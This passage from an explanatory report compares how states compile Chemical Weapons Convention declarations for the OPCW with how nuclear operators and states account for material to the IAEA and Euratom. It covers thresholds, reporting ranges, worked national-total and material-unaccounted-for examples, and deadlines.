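Singapore asks for more detail when chemicals share a customs code. The National Environment Agency's *Chemicals Classified Under HS Codes Controlled by PCD(HS)* (2023) lists each controlled chemical with its customs code, its own national product code and its CAS number, an identifier that the American Chemical Society's Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to individual substances. An official can then tell which chemical is in a shipment even if the customs code covers dozens.

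CAS numbers are much more precise than customs codes, but different forms of the same chemical can have different numbers, and a mixture that contains a listed chemical may have its own number.

Customs data cover only goods that cross a border, so a plant that makes a precursor from domestic ingredients and sells it to a domestic customer does not appear in them. An importer can also use the wrong customs code, by mistake or on purpose. The OPCW recommends training customs officers in the Convention's trade rules, which should help with the mistakes. Its comparison of exporters' and importers' figures can also point to an unknown trader, but only after states have filed their declarations.

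### Registers that exist for other reasons

Chemical companies already report to governments about safety, pollution and workplace hazards, and Sweden built its declaration system on this existing reporting. It already controlled chemical products that posed a risk to health or the environment, and according to Tanzman and Kellman, it needed only a minor change in the scope of those controls to obtain the data for Schedule 2 and 3 declarations. For Schedule 1 chemicals, it used the licensing rules for military equipment.

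Safety registers are useful because companies join them for reasons that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The national authority can search a register for scheduled chemicals even if the companies don't know that the chemicals are scheduled. Companies also avoid reporting the same facts twice.

What a register covers depends on its original purpose. A register of products on the market may omit an intermediate that never leaves the plant. A register of hazardous substances may omit some discrete organic chemicals, since many chemicals in that class pose no particular danger.

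The authority also needs the right to see the data, since another agency may have collected them under a promise of confidentiality. Finland's rules gave its national authority the right to get the information it needed from other authorities. Switzerland placed an information service under the federal public prosecutor to gather and pass on data for both declarations and criminal cases. This arrangement makes it easier to combine scattered information, but companies may speak less freely to an office that also serves prosecutors.

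### Associations, suppliers and help lines

Governments also try to reach companies through their trade associations and suppliers. Since 2014 the OPCW has held annual meetings of national authorities and the chemical industry. One of their main aims is to raise awareness of the Convention's requirements (OPCW, 2019), but the people who attend already know about the Convention. A trade association can inform its members, but it is less likely to reach a small importer, or a textile or cosmetics firm that belongs to a different association.

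Suppliers may be better able to reach companies that must report. The OPCW suggests that governments encourage chemical companies to tell customers when a purchase might require them to make a declaration. A supplier knows what it sold and to whom, and it can put a notice on the invoice. The notice would reach the cosmetics firm if its supplier included one, but not a plant that makes the chemical itself. The suggestion is only a best practice, so a supplier that ignores it breaks no OPCW rule.

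A company that suspects it may be covered can find plenty of guidance. The UK government (2025) publishes examples of chemicals that must be declared and chemicals that need not be, together with processes that don't count as production. The US government (2006) wrote a compliance handbook for chemical companies around the world, with a step-by-step method for deciding whether they have anything to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), one of a series of bulletins, explains the difference between a "plant" and a "plant site", which can determine whether a company has to file.

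A company can also ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a formal "chemical determination". It sends the chemical's name, the CAS number if there is one, and the structural formula if the regulations don't list the chemical individually. If the information isn't enough, BIS returns the request and explains what is missing. Companies can call a separate telephone line with questions about the rules and forms.

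These services improve declarations and probably bring in some firms that were unsure whether they had to report. They don't reach companies that never think to ask, so an authority needs at least one source, such as customs records or a safety register, that doesn't depend on the company's initiative.

### Nuclear research and equipment without a licence

Nuclear authorities can find the companies that must report more easily. A state that licenses everyone who holds nuclear material already has a list of who must report under its basic safeguards agreement. The list may miss those who hold material illegally or have forgotten an old source, but it includes the ordinary users.

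The Additional Protocol removes much of this advantage because it also covers equipment manufacture and research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel) that involve no nuclear material. The state must also declare uranium and thorium mining, and its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, with updates by 15 May each year.

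Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, describe finding the organisations that must report as one of the most daunting tasks for a state. They worked at three US national laboratories that help other countries with their declarations. In their example, a country with a research reactor has a well-established procedure for reporting the reactor's fuel, but may not know about a university laboratory doing fuel-cycle research or a private company that makes components for a nuclear facility.

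One method relies on public information. The authority first lists every organisation that might be involved in reportable activities, including universities and hospitals. It then picks sources, such as company websites, trade publications, local news and research journals, and writes search terms for them. Next it decides who will search, how often, and how to judge whether a source is credible. The suggested frequency is weekly for general news and yearly for scientific publications. Finally, the authority needs a procedure for following up on what it finds and storing the results.

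An official can then check each activity they find with the AP Declaration Helper, a program that the US nuclear security agency developed with the IAEA. The official answers yes-or-no questions, and the program indicates whether the activity is likely to be declarable. The user needs to know the technical details of the activity but not the text of the protocol. Kovacic and colleagues advise also keeping a record of activities judged not declarable. The state can then explain its decision if the IAEA asks why a laboratory was missing from the declaration, and next year's staff don't have to repeat the work.

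In workshops for countries preparing their first declaration, officials try all of this. They search in teams, compare their findings, test them with the program and leave with a draft. Kovacic and colleagues do not report how many undeclared sites these searches found, so it is hard to judge how much the searches add.

The method should work better for universities than for manufacturers, because academics publish their results and list their projects online. A workshop that makes precision parts for a single customer may have no website, or describe its products in terms that no search would connect with nuclear work. Export licences could reveal some of these firms, but not those that sell only domestically.

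After finding an organisation, the authority has to explain why it wants the data, because most newly discovered laboratories and companies know nothing about safeguards. A laboratory without nuclear material has no licence to lose if it refuses, so the state also needs a law that lets the authority demand the information.

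## How plant figures become a national chemical declaration

Once a national authority knows which companies must report, it has to turn their filings into a declaration for the OPCW. It follows a fixed annual cycle, declaring first the planned production for each year and then the actual production.

### The annual cycle

A state sends the OPCW an "annual declaration on anticipated activities" before the year begins and an "annual declaration on past activities" after it ends. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, the Convention makes the first due 60 days before the year begins, in early November, and the second due 90 days after it ends, at the end of March. American companies use the same two names for their filings with BIS.

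For a Schedule 3 chemical made in 2025, the American steps were:

1. By 3 September 2024, any plant site that expected to make more than 30 tonnes at one of its plants filed its plans with BIS.
2. By early November 2024, the United States had to send those plans to the OPCW.
3. During 2025, a company that wanted to start making another Schedule 3 chemical, use another plant or move into a higher production range had to tell BIS at least 15 days ahead.
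4. By 28 February 2026, the sites declared what they had made, and traders reported what they had imported and exported.
5. By 31 March 2026, the United States had to send the OPCW the site declarations for 2025, together with the national totals.

For each Schedule 2 chemical, the company's plans give the quantity it expects to make, process or consume and the months in which it will do so. The company must file again if a starting or ending date moves by more than three months. For a Schedule 3 chemical, it gives only a broad quantity range and the purpose of production.

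The treaty's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals* requires national totals only "for the previous calendar year", so a trader has nothing to file in September.

Plants that make other discrete organic chemicals don't file plans either. The OPCW therefore has only old figures for choosing which sites to inspect at the start of a year. BIS's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) includes an optional form for a site whose output has dropped below 200 tonnes. If the site files it by 15 December, the OPCW will not select it during the first 90 days of the next year, by which time the new declarations are due. A site can send a short certificate instead of a full declaration if nothing has changed, including its contact person's telephone number.

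### Declarations and reports

Under the CWCR, companies file declarations and reports on trade. Declarations reach the OPCW with the site's details, while reports enter only the national totals. A site files a declaration if it made more of a chemical than the limit or, for Schedule 2 chemicals, processed or consumed more than the limit. Trading companies file reports, as do sites whose trade exceeds the reporting limit.

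Whether a company files a declaration or a report depends more on what it does with a chemical than on how much it handles. A distributor that makes no triethanolamine but exports 5,000 tonnes of it a year files a report, while a plant that makes 31 tonnes files a declaration. The distributor is also not subject to routine inspections because, as BIS explains, companies that file only reports are not "declared".

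A site that makes 100 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical and imports 50 tonnes of another must both declare the production and report the imports, though it can do so in one filing. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises that the government will not give the OPCW any individual company's Schedule 3 trade figures, so the OPCW knows where the site is and roughly how much it makes, but not how much it imports.

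Schedule 2 appears to offer less privacy. The OPCW's *EDNA User Guide*, the manual for an older version of its declaration software, lists fields for each Schedule 2 site's imports and exports as well as its production, processing and consumption.

### What a plant site enters on the forms

A Schedule 3 declaration starts with a certificate, signed by the owner, the operator or a senior manager, that the information is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. The company then gives the site's address and the coordinates of its centre, and identifies each declared plant by building and type of product. If the site is subject to OPCW inspection, the company must also name someone the Commerce Department can reach at any hour.

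The company fills in a separate form for each Schedule 3 chemical. It ticks one or more purposes: using the chemical on the spot as it forms, storing or using it on the site to make something else, or transferring it to another company or industry. It doesn't give an exact production figure. Instead, it ticks one of five ranges:

- 30 to 200 tonnes
- above 200 to 1,000 tonnes
- above 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes
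- above 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes
- above 100,000 tonnes

To find the right range, the company first works out which output counts. A Schedule 3 chemical in a mixture counts only if it makes up at least 80 percent of the mixture, and then only the chemical's own weight counts. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a mixture has 81 tonnes to declare if the chemical makes up 81 percent of it, but nothing to declare if it makes up 79 percent.

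The company then adds up the output of every plant on the site that made more than 30 tonnes of the chemical. It leaves out any plant that made less, even if another plant there made far more. It rounds the sum to the nearest 10 tonnes and ticks the range it falls in.

A site becomes subject to routine inspection when it makes more than 200 tonnes. But a site that made 204 tonnes rounds its output to 200 and so ticks the lowest range. Anyone who relied on the range alone would conclude that the OPCW could not inspect the site.

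Companies must give specific figures for imports and exports. They add up the year's trade in the chemical with each country and round each total to the nearest 0.1 tonnes. They must also give specific quantities for Schedule 2 chemicals, rounding the agent BZ to the nearest 0.1 kilograms, PFIB and the Amiton family to the nearest kilogram, and all others to the nearest 10 kilograms.

### Checks, returned filings and amendments

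After a company's first filing, BIS gives the site and each declared plant a code, which the company uses from then on. These codes normally stay the same when the site is sold, so BIS can follow a plant through changes of name and owner. If a figure looks wrong, BIS can ask the contact person named on the certificate.

National totals exclude figures from filings that BIS returns as unnecessary. For the filings it keeps, one basic check is whether a company's or country's trade figures add up. The OPCW's software runs this check and warns a national authority if the figures for individual countries don't match the total for imports or exports. The OPCW also cautions that a declaration without warnings may still contain errors. Arithmetic checks can't detect a plant that consistently understated its output.

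Reporting in ranges makes the duty to correct mistakes fairly light for Schedule 3 production. A company must amend its filing within 15 days if the range, the chemical, the purpose or the number of plants changes. A site that declared 400 tonnes and later finds that it made 900 doesn't have to amend, because both amounts are in the range from 200 to 1,000 tonnes. It could also raise its planned output from 400 to 900 tonnes without telling BIS in advance. But a trader must amend its report for any change in the quantity or in the country it traded with.

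BIS passes some amendments on to the OPCW. If a declared site gets a new owner or a new contact person, the OPCW needs to know before it sends inspectors.

### How to calculate the national total

For each Schedule 3 chemical, a state must declare how much the country produced, imported and exported in the past year, and break down the trade by partner country. Under the American limits, the sums are:

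- **Production:** the output of every plant that made more than 30 tonnes of the chemical.
- **Exports to a country:** the exports to that country by every company that had to report its trade in the chemical.
- **Imports from a country:** the same sum for imports.
- **Total exports and imports:** the sums for all partner countries added together.

For a Schedule 2 chemical, the state also adds up how much its companies processed and consumed. It totals each activity separately, because a tonne that a company makes and exports should appear under both production and exports.

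The state enters the results on two standard OPCW forms. *Form 3.1 Aggregate National Data* (2013) gives the quantities produced, imported and exported for one chemical. *Form 3.1.1 Aggregate National Data* (2013) lists the imports and exports for each partner country.

An official can calculate the national totals by hand or let the OPCW's software add up the figures for individual facilities. The software combines the declared sites with entries the official makes only for the calculation, which can include small plants, traders and customs data. These entries count toward the totals, but the OPCW doesn't receive separate declarations for them.

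Countries differ in which small producers they count. The American total leaves out plants that made 30 tonnes or less, because their owners are not required to file. Britain has no such minimum, so it can include them.

India applies the Schedule 2 limits to the country as a whole, according to a table from NACWC, its national authority. If three plants each processed 400 kilograms of a part B precursor, the national figure would be 1.2 tonnes, over the 1-tonne limit. In the United States, none of the three plants would have to file.

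A state can also enter "< threshold" instead of a number, which the OPCW's software allows under a decision by the member states' conference. This presumably means there was some activity, but less than the threshold. The OPCW therefore cannot assume that two countries' totals for the same chemical cover the same kinds of companies.

### A worked example

Suppose three American companies made thionyl chloride, a Schedule 3 precursor, in 2025. Plant A made 400 tonnes, plant B 45 and plant C 20, each on its own site. The companies sold all of it within the United States. Trader D bought some and exported 59.8 tonnes to Mexico and 0.2 tonnes to Kenya. Nobody imported any. All these figures are invented.

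| Company | What BIS receives | What the OPCW receives about this company |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A (400 tonnes made) | A declaration with the range "above 200 to 1,000" | The site's details and the range |
| Plant B (45 tonnes made) | A declaration with the range "30 to 200" | The site's details and the range |
| Plant C (20 tonnes made) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trader D (60 tonnes exported) | A report of 59.8 tonnes to Mexico and 0.2 to Kenya | Nothing |

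Plants A and B must declare because each made more than 30 tonnes. Only plant A is subject to routine inspection, because it made more than 200 tonnes. Plant C made 20 tonnes, so it has no duty to file. If its owner files anyway, BIS returns the form, and the 20 tonnes still don't count toward the national declaration.

Trader D must report because its exports exceed 30 tonnes, and it must list every country it shipped to, however small the amount. Under the old rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), companies left out a country if the year's trade with it was 0.3 tonnes or less, so Trader D would have listed only Mexico.

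The national totals should therefore be:

- **Produced:** 400 + 45 = 445 tonnes
- **Imported:** 0 tonnes
- **Exported:** 59.8 + 0.2 = 60 tonnes

The OPCW sees the export total and the two destinations, but it doesn't learn that a single trader shipped everything.

The OPCW's form requires a quantity for total production, but BIS has only ranges from plants A and B. Added together, they show that the plants made between 230 and 1,200 tonnes, which is not enough for BIS to work out the total of 445 tonnes. Neither the company forms nor the Schedule 3 regulations explain how the government arrives at an exact figure. It could ask the two companies, since it has the power to request information about their production, but this is a guess about what happens in practice.

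If the United States sends the correct total, the OPCW can work out more about the plants than their declared ranges show. Plant B made between 30 and 200 tonnes, and the two plants together made 445. Plant A must therefore have made between 245 and 415 tonnes, a much narrower range than it declared.

Grouping the plants differently wouldn't change the total. If all three stood on one site, its operator would add 400 and 45 tonnes, leave out plant C's 20, and tick "above 200 to 1,000". The OPCW would then receive one range instead of two.

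The country's actual output was 465 tonnes, so the total under American rules leaves out about 4 percent. Under British rules, plant C would also file, and the total would be 465 tonnes.

### What the totals leave out

In the example, the missing 20 tonnes make little difference. But if ten plants each made 29 tonnes, the United States would have produced 290 tonnes without declaring any of it. The same applies to traders. The limit is meant to spare small firms the paperwork, but it applies to each company and plant separately, so it doesn't cap the total a country can leave out.

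The totals also show little about what happens to a chemical after production. The example's figures show that 385 of the 445 declared tonnes stayed in the country. Companies don't declare consumption of Schedule 3 chemicals, and a plant that sells its output ticks "transfer to other company or industry" without naming the buyer. So the OPCW cannot tell whether a battery maker has used the 385 tonnes or someone is storing them in a warehouse.

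The OPCW also can't repeat the government's calculation, because it doesn't have the traders' reports. It can compare the export figure with what Mexico and Kenya declare, but it has no foreign figure to compare with production. In the example, any total between 230 and 1,200 tonnes would be consistent with the site declarations.

Aggregation protects companies less well when few of them make a chemical. A sole producer's output is the national total, so the OPCW can see it even though the company declared only a range. Such cases are probably common. NACWC counted 39 declared Schedule 3 sites in India in 2019, and the schedule has 17 chemicals. If each site made only one of them, each chemical would have just over two sites on average, even though India has a large chemical industry.

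The treaty doesn't explain why its negotiators accepted national totals for so much of this activity, but the rest of the text suggests a reason. A list of a company's foreign customers is valuable to its competitors, and totals fit the confidentiality annex's principle of collecting only the minimum data needed. The OPCW gets site-by-site data on where the large producers are, which it needs to choose plants for inspection. It needs only national figures to compare one country's exports with another's imports.

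On that reasoning, the compromise is sensible for large plants and ordinary trade. It is weaker against someone who buys small amounts of a precursor from several suppliers, because the OPCW never sees the individual sales. To find out who sent the 0.2 tonnes to Kenya, the OPCW would have to ask the US government.

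## How a nuclear plant's ledger becomes a state report to the IAEA

States send chemical declarations to the OPCW twice a year, and much of the data is given as national totals. They report to the IAEA as often as every month and list individual batches of nuclear material. The IAEA needs this detail because it has to establish whether a plant really has the material its records show.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear accounting to a bank's accounts. Guards and vaults stop some thieves, but good accounts reveal a loss no matter who took the money or how. The state's checks correspond to the bank's internal audit, and the IAEA's to the external one. But a banknote's exact value is printed on it, whereas a plant can only estimate how much uranium is in a drum of powder by weighing and sampling it, so accounts at plants that handle loose material rarely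 balance to the gram.

### Areas and batches

An operator keeps separate accounts for each material balance area. It measures what enters, leaves and remains in the area at "key measurement points".

Most facilities are a single material balance area. For a plant that makes reactor fuel, the IAEA suggests three: a store for incoming material, the production area and a store for finished fuel. The stores hold large amounts, but mostly in containers that staff can count. Most measurement error arises in production, and a loss there is easier to notice when the stores have their own accounts. A state can also put several small users, such as hospitals and universities, into one area.

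An area's boundaries partly determine what the IAEA learns. The state reports material that crosses a boundary, but not material that moves within the area, unless the material itself changes, as when natural uranium becomes enriched uranium. The state and the IAEA therefore negotiate the areas and measurement points for each plant and record them in a document called a "facility attachment".

Within an area, the operator accounts for material in batches. A batch is a portion of material that the operator handles as a unit and describes with a single set of specifications or measurements. It can be one cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, or 20 drums of uranium oxide, provided the drums are all of the same type and the oxide in them has the same physical and chemical form.

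### The operator's records

Accounting records show how much nuclear material the plant has, where it is and what has changed. When 20 drums arrive at a fuel plant, for example, the staff typically record them as follows:

1. They fill in a form with the date, the type of change, the sender, the batch name, the number of drums and the weight. They also note whether the weight is their own measurement or the sender's.
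2. They enter the delivery in a journal, which lists all changes in order of date. Plants with few changes or a computerised system often skip this step.
3. They add the weight to the ledger for that type of material. Plutonium, enriched uranium, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium each have their own ledger.

The ledger opens with the result of the last stocktaking. Its balance after each entry is the "book inventory", the amount that should be in the area. Because every form has a number, an inspector can trace a ledger entry back to the original scale reading.

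Operating records contain the evidence behind these figures, such as calibrations of tanks and scales, laboratory results, and a description of how staff carried out the stocktaking. They matter most at reactors, because the operator can't weigh the plutonium that forms inside the fuel and has to calculate the amount from records of the reactor's power and the position of each fuel element. The operator then adds this amount to the plutonium ledger.

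The IAEA recommends that the people who keep the accounts not also run the plant. It also advises the state to require notice of events that have not yet changed the ledger, such as a planned export or a stocktaking date.

### Three reports and their deadlines

From these records, the operator and the state prepare three kinds of report for each area:

| Report | What it contains | When the IAEA must get it |
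|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Every receipt, shipment or other change, batch by batch | Within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened or the operator established it |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present on the day of the stocktaking | With the material balance report |
| Material balance report | Opening stock, the total for each type of change, closing stock and any difference | Within 30 days of the stocktaking |

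The state also sends an initial report on all the nuclear material it has. This report is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the safeguards agreement takes effect.

A state must report a 1 March shipment to the IAEA by 30 April, so the delay is at most about two months. For a Schedule 3 chemical that a plant makes in January, the delay can be almost 15 months.

States divide the work between operator and government in different ways. An operator can write the finished reports and send them to the IAEA through the state authority, but the IAEA recommends that the operator supply the data and the authority finalise the reports. In the European Union, operators file with a regional authority, Euratom.

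An authority that approves reports slowly can make the country's reports late. According to an IAEA guide to reporting (2016), delays often occur because someone in the chain of approval doesn't know the deadline. The IAEA measures timeliness by the date the authority sends the report, and it mentions significant delays in its annual report on safeguards.

### Code 10

All three reports use a format called Code 10, named after its place in the "subsidiary arrangements", the technical documents that accompany a safeguards agreement. The format has two versions, one with fixed fields and one with labelled fields. The IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017) contains the model text for the labelled version.

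In that version, each piece of information has a three-digit label. Label 307 identifies the material balance area, for example, and label 411 the type of change. Two-letter codes stand for the changes themselves:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RD, SD | Receipt from, or shipment to, another area in the same country |
| RF, SF | Import or export |
| NP, LN | Material produced or used up by nuclear reactions |
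| LD | Measured waste that is no longer suitable for nuclear use |
| LA, GA | Accidental loss or gain |
| DI | Difference between the sender's and the receiver's measurements |

For a domestic shipment, the sender's report must identify the area that receives the material, and the receiver's report must identify the sender. The IAEA therefore gets two reports of the same transfer and can compare them. The chemical system has no equivalent check, because Schedule 3 producers don't name their buyers.

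Code 10 also makes it harder to change old figures without the IAEA noticing. The state numbers all reports for each area consecutively, whatever their type, so a missing report leaves a gap in the sequence. To correct a line, the state sends a new entry that identifies the report and line it replaces, and the IAEA keeps a history of the changes. States can add an explanation, such as the cause of an accidental loss, in a "concise note".

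A plant's records usually don't include the line numbers that the state uses in its reports. The IAEA therefore advises states to set up a system that links each reported line to the plant's record. Without one, an official who receives a question from the IAEA may have to search the plant's files to find the right drum.

### The balance

At the end of each period, the operator takes stock and compares the result with the ledger. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

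**MUF = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock**

In an invented example, a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, receives 200 kilograms and ships 180. The ledger balance at the end of the year is 500 + 200 − 180 = 520 kilograms, but staff find 519.4. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 520 − 519.4 = 0.6 kilograms.

States report enriched uranium and plutonium in grams, and other uranium and thorium in kilograms. If the plant is a single area, its material balance report would contain these lines:

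| Entry | Grams |
|---|---|
| Opening physical stock | 500,000 |
| Receipts | 200,000 |
| Shipments | 180,000 |
| Book stock | 520,000 |
| Closing physical stock | 519,400 |
| Material unaccounted for | 600 |

The IAEA can check this report against the other two. The deliveries in the inventory change reports should add up to 200,000 grams and the shipments to 180,000 grams. The batches in the physical inventory listing should add up to 519,400 grams.

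A positive figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) means the staff found less than they expected, and a negative figure means they found more. The IAEA expects MUF to be zero at a power reactor, where the material is in separate fuel elements. At a plant that handles powder or liquid, it expects some difference, because every measurement has an error and material can build up in equipment where nobody measures it.

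The significance of a 0.6-kilogram MUF depends on how precisely the plant measures. Suppose the opening and closing stocks each have a standard error of 0.4 kilograms, and the receipts and shipments 0.2 kilograms each. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the MUF is √(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.63 kilograms, so a difference of 0.6 kilograms is ordinary. If each of the four errors were only 0.1 kilograms, the standard error of the MUF would be 0.2 kilograms, and the difference would be three times that. Measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about once in 370 balances.

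This calculation doesn't account for a scale that always reads slightly too high, because that error doesn't average out. The IAEA therefore wants plants to estimate systematic errors as well as random ones.

Part of the MUF can also come from another plant's scales. A plant must first report a delivery at the sender's weight. If it then measures the 200 kilograms in the example at 199.7, it reports a shipper-receiver difference of 0.3 kilograms, which lowers the book stock to 519.7 kilograms and the MUF to 0.3. The two plants can compare scales to explain the shipper-receiver difference, so only the remaining 0.3 kilograms needs an explanation inside the receiving plant.

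### What the state and the IAEA do with the result

The state authority should set limits in advance for material unaccounted for (MUF) and measurement error, and a procedure for when a plant exceeds them. Its staff check the operator's calculation, and its inspectors can examine the records, watch the stocktaking and take their own measurements. If they suspect that material is missing, the authority has to investigate. Under the IAEA's guide, a state must send a special report within 72 hours of an unusual event such as a possible loss.

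Some of these investigations find a clerical error. In one case in the guide, a facility had a large unexpected MUF because someone had recorded a shipment of natural uranium fuel as low-enriched uranium. The plant would have appeared to have too much low-enriched uranium and too little natural uranium. The inventory change report helped reveal the cause.

The authority also has to look at several years together, because each new period opens with the stock that the staff found. In the example, the next year begins with 519.4 kilograms, and the missing 0.6 drops out of the new balance. If the plant lost 0.6 kilograms every year for ten years, each report would show only that year's 0.6, although the total would be 6 kilograms. Random errors should partly cancel out over the years, so a MUF that is positive year after year suggests a biased instrument, an unrecorded loss or a theft.

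The IAEA verifies the operator's figures before accepting them, then evaluates whether the MUF is significant. For each area, it must state the MUF and the limits of accuracy, so in the example it might report 0.6 kilograms, plus or minus 1.3.

The IAEA describes a MUF as an estimate of the amount that "might have been available for diversion", so it doesn't prove that anyone diverted material. A real loss is also possible when the MUF is zero, if the error limits are wide. The IAEA's ability to detect a theft therefore depends in part on the plant's instruments, which is a good reason for the state to set standards for them.

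Twice a year, the IAEA also sends the state a statement of its book inventory for each area. The authority compares the statement with its own records and works with the IAEA to resolve any differences. Sometimes a difference arises only because the two entered the same correction in different periods.

### Itemised data and totals

The main difference from the chemical system is that the nuclear authority sends the IAEA the individual entries as well as the sums. The IAEA can therefore repeat the state's arithmetic, which the OPCW cannot do.

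| | Nuclear material under full safeguards | Schedule 3 chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Production and processing | Weight of each batch that enters or leaves an area, or that changes category | A range for each declared site, and a national total |
| Domestic transfers | Each one, with sender and receiver | No buyer named |
| Stock on hand | Every batch at the stocktaking | Not declared |
| Imports and exports | By batch and area | National totals by partner country |

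Such accounts would be hard to keep for most chemicals. Once a factory turns a precursor into plastic or a battery component, there is no precursor left to count. Uranium remains uranium through most of the fuel cycle, and a reactor operator can calculate how much the reactor uses up.

Nuclear reporting rules also allow totals for material that is far from usable in a weapon. Under an Additional Protocol, a state declares where its uranium mines are and how much each could produce, but it reports their actual output only as a combined figure. The IAEA can ask for the output of a single mine.

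Similar rules apply to stocks of uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. The state lists each location that has more than 10 tonnes. It reports locations with between 1 and 10 tonnes only as a national total, and only if that total exceeds 10 tonnes. Three warehouses with 4 tonnes each would appear as a single figure of 12 tonnes, while two such warehouses would not appear.

### States with little material

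Many states have no reactor and only small amounts of nuclear material, for example in hospitals or research laboratories. These states can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most detailed reporting. To qualify, a state must stay below the limits in paragraph 37 of the model agreement, which include 1 kilogram of plutonium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium.

The original version of the protocol exempted a state from sending the IAEA an initial report on its material and suspended the IAEA's right to carry out routine inspections. The IAEA therefore depended largely on the state's own judgement that it was below the limits.

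In 2005 the IAEA's board revised the standard text of the small quantities protocol. A state that accepts the new version must send an initial report, tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and allow inspections. A state that already has a facility, or has decided to build one, can't use the protocol. The old terms can remain in force for states that haven't agreed to the change.

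This is a sensible way to spare small states paperwork, but only if someone in the government knows what material the country has. Even a state that doesn't have to send monthly reports needs some kind of national inventory to tell whether it qualifies.

### The American arrangement

Under its voluntary offer agreement, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, which excludes those "of direct national security significance." The IAEA chooses facilities from this list. The State Department submits the list to Congress, which can disapprove it.

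The rules for private operators are in Part 75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) administers. Under the rules as they stood in September 2012, the IAEA could select a plant for full safeguards, including inspections, or require only accounting reports, without any right to inspect. The NRC informed the operator in writing, and the duty to file these reports began with that notice.

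A selected plant then had to do the following:

- **Describe the facility.** The operator sent details of the layout, the flow of material and the accounting procedures. It could propose a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process, to limit what the IAEA learned about it.
- **Send an opening inventory.** This was due within 20 days after the end of the month in which the NRC asked for it.
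- **Report changes.** The American version of the inventory change report is the Nuclear Material Transaction Report, which began as a paper form numbered 741.
- **Report each stocktaking.** Form 742 contains the material balance and Form 742C the list of batches. Both were due within 30 days after the start of the stocktaking, unless the licence set a different date.
- **Give notice of some transfers.** The operator had to tell the NRC at least 20 days before it prepared material for shipment to an American site that was not on the eligible list. Small samples were exempt.

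If the American agreement sets the same deadline as the model text, an operator that takes all 30 days to submit its stocktaking report would leave the government almost no time to check it. By comparison, the government has about a month to check chemical declarations.

The reports go into the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), the national database that the NRC shares with the Energy Department. The government uses it for its own accounts and for reports to the IAEA. American plants must follow domestic accounting rules whether or not the IAEA selects them, so the government has records on many plants for which it doesn't send the IAEA these reports. In a state without nuclear weapons, by contrast, the national accounts and the reports to the IAEA should cover the same peaceful material, apart from exemptions.

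The NRC also has more power over its operators than BIS has over chemical companies. It can suspend or revoke the licence of an operator that breaks the rules. Wilful violations of the accounting rules can also be crimes, except for violations of the provisions that implement the Additional Protocol, which the NRC did not issue under the sections of the law that carry criminal penalties.

Two US agencies collect Additional Protocol declarations from private organisations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers those that hold or have applied for a nuclear licence or certificate. These organisations must report activities such as fuel-cycle research by 31 January each year, or send a "no change" report if nothing has changed. Companies and universities outside the NRC's system, such as a manufacturer of zirconium tubes that never handles nuclear material, report to the Commerce Department's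 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under its Additional Protocol Regulations. The Commerce Department and the NRC use joint forms, so licensed and unlicensed laboratories answer much the same questions.

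## Regional authorities: Euratom and the Brazilian-Argentine agency

A nuclear plant in Germany or Spain sends its nuclear material accounts to the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, rather than to its own government. Argentina and Brazil have national authorities, but a joint agency also inspects the plants in both countries. The United Kingdom belonged to the European system until the end of 2020, and then had to run its own.

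### How Euratom collects the accounts

The European Commission runs the European system under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to ensure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its intended use (European Commission, 2025). Euratom inspectors were already visiting plants before the NPT took effect, so the member countries without nuclear weapons negotiated with the IAEA as a group.

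The result was an agreement known as INFCIRC/193. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) lists seven European countries, Euratom and the IAEA as parties. According to its preamble, the countries had given their common institutions powers that can take direct effect in national law. Unlike the IAEA, the Commission can therefore issue regulations that bind operators directly in every member state.

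The agreement took effect in February 1977 and now covers the 26 EU members without nuclear weapons. France has a separate agreement. The Commission's rules also apply to France's civil material, but not to the material and plants that France assigns to defence.

The rules for operators changed recently. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced a regulation from 2005 on 6 July 2025, although operators keep the old accounting formats until October 2028. Reporting now works as follows:

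1. At least 200 days before a new plant receives its first nuclear material, the operator sends the Commission a full description of the plant.
2. The Commission consults the operator and the member state. It then issues a decision that fixes the plant's material balance areas, measurement points and stocktaking procedures. The operator receives the decision, and the government gets a copy.
3. Within 15 days after the end of each month, the operator reports every change in its stock. If nothing changed, it reports the old balance again.
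4. The operator takes stock every calendar year and sends the results within 30 days.
5. The Commission checks the accounts, sends its own inspectors and reports to the IAEA.

If the IAEA's usual deadline of 30 days after the end of the month applies, the Commission has about two weeks to check a monthly report and pass it on.

The Commission also collects data that the IAEA doesn't routinely need. For example, operators report each year how much ore left each mine. They also label material with codes for the promises Euratom has made to supplier countries. If an export needs a supplier's consent, the operator has to wait until the Commission confirms that consent.

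National governments still have a role in reporting. A national authority can report on behalf of a group of small holders if together they hold no more than one effective kilogram. The member state also remains responsible for the parts of the Additional Protocol declaration that cover buildings without nuclear material.

### The dispute over duplicated inspections

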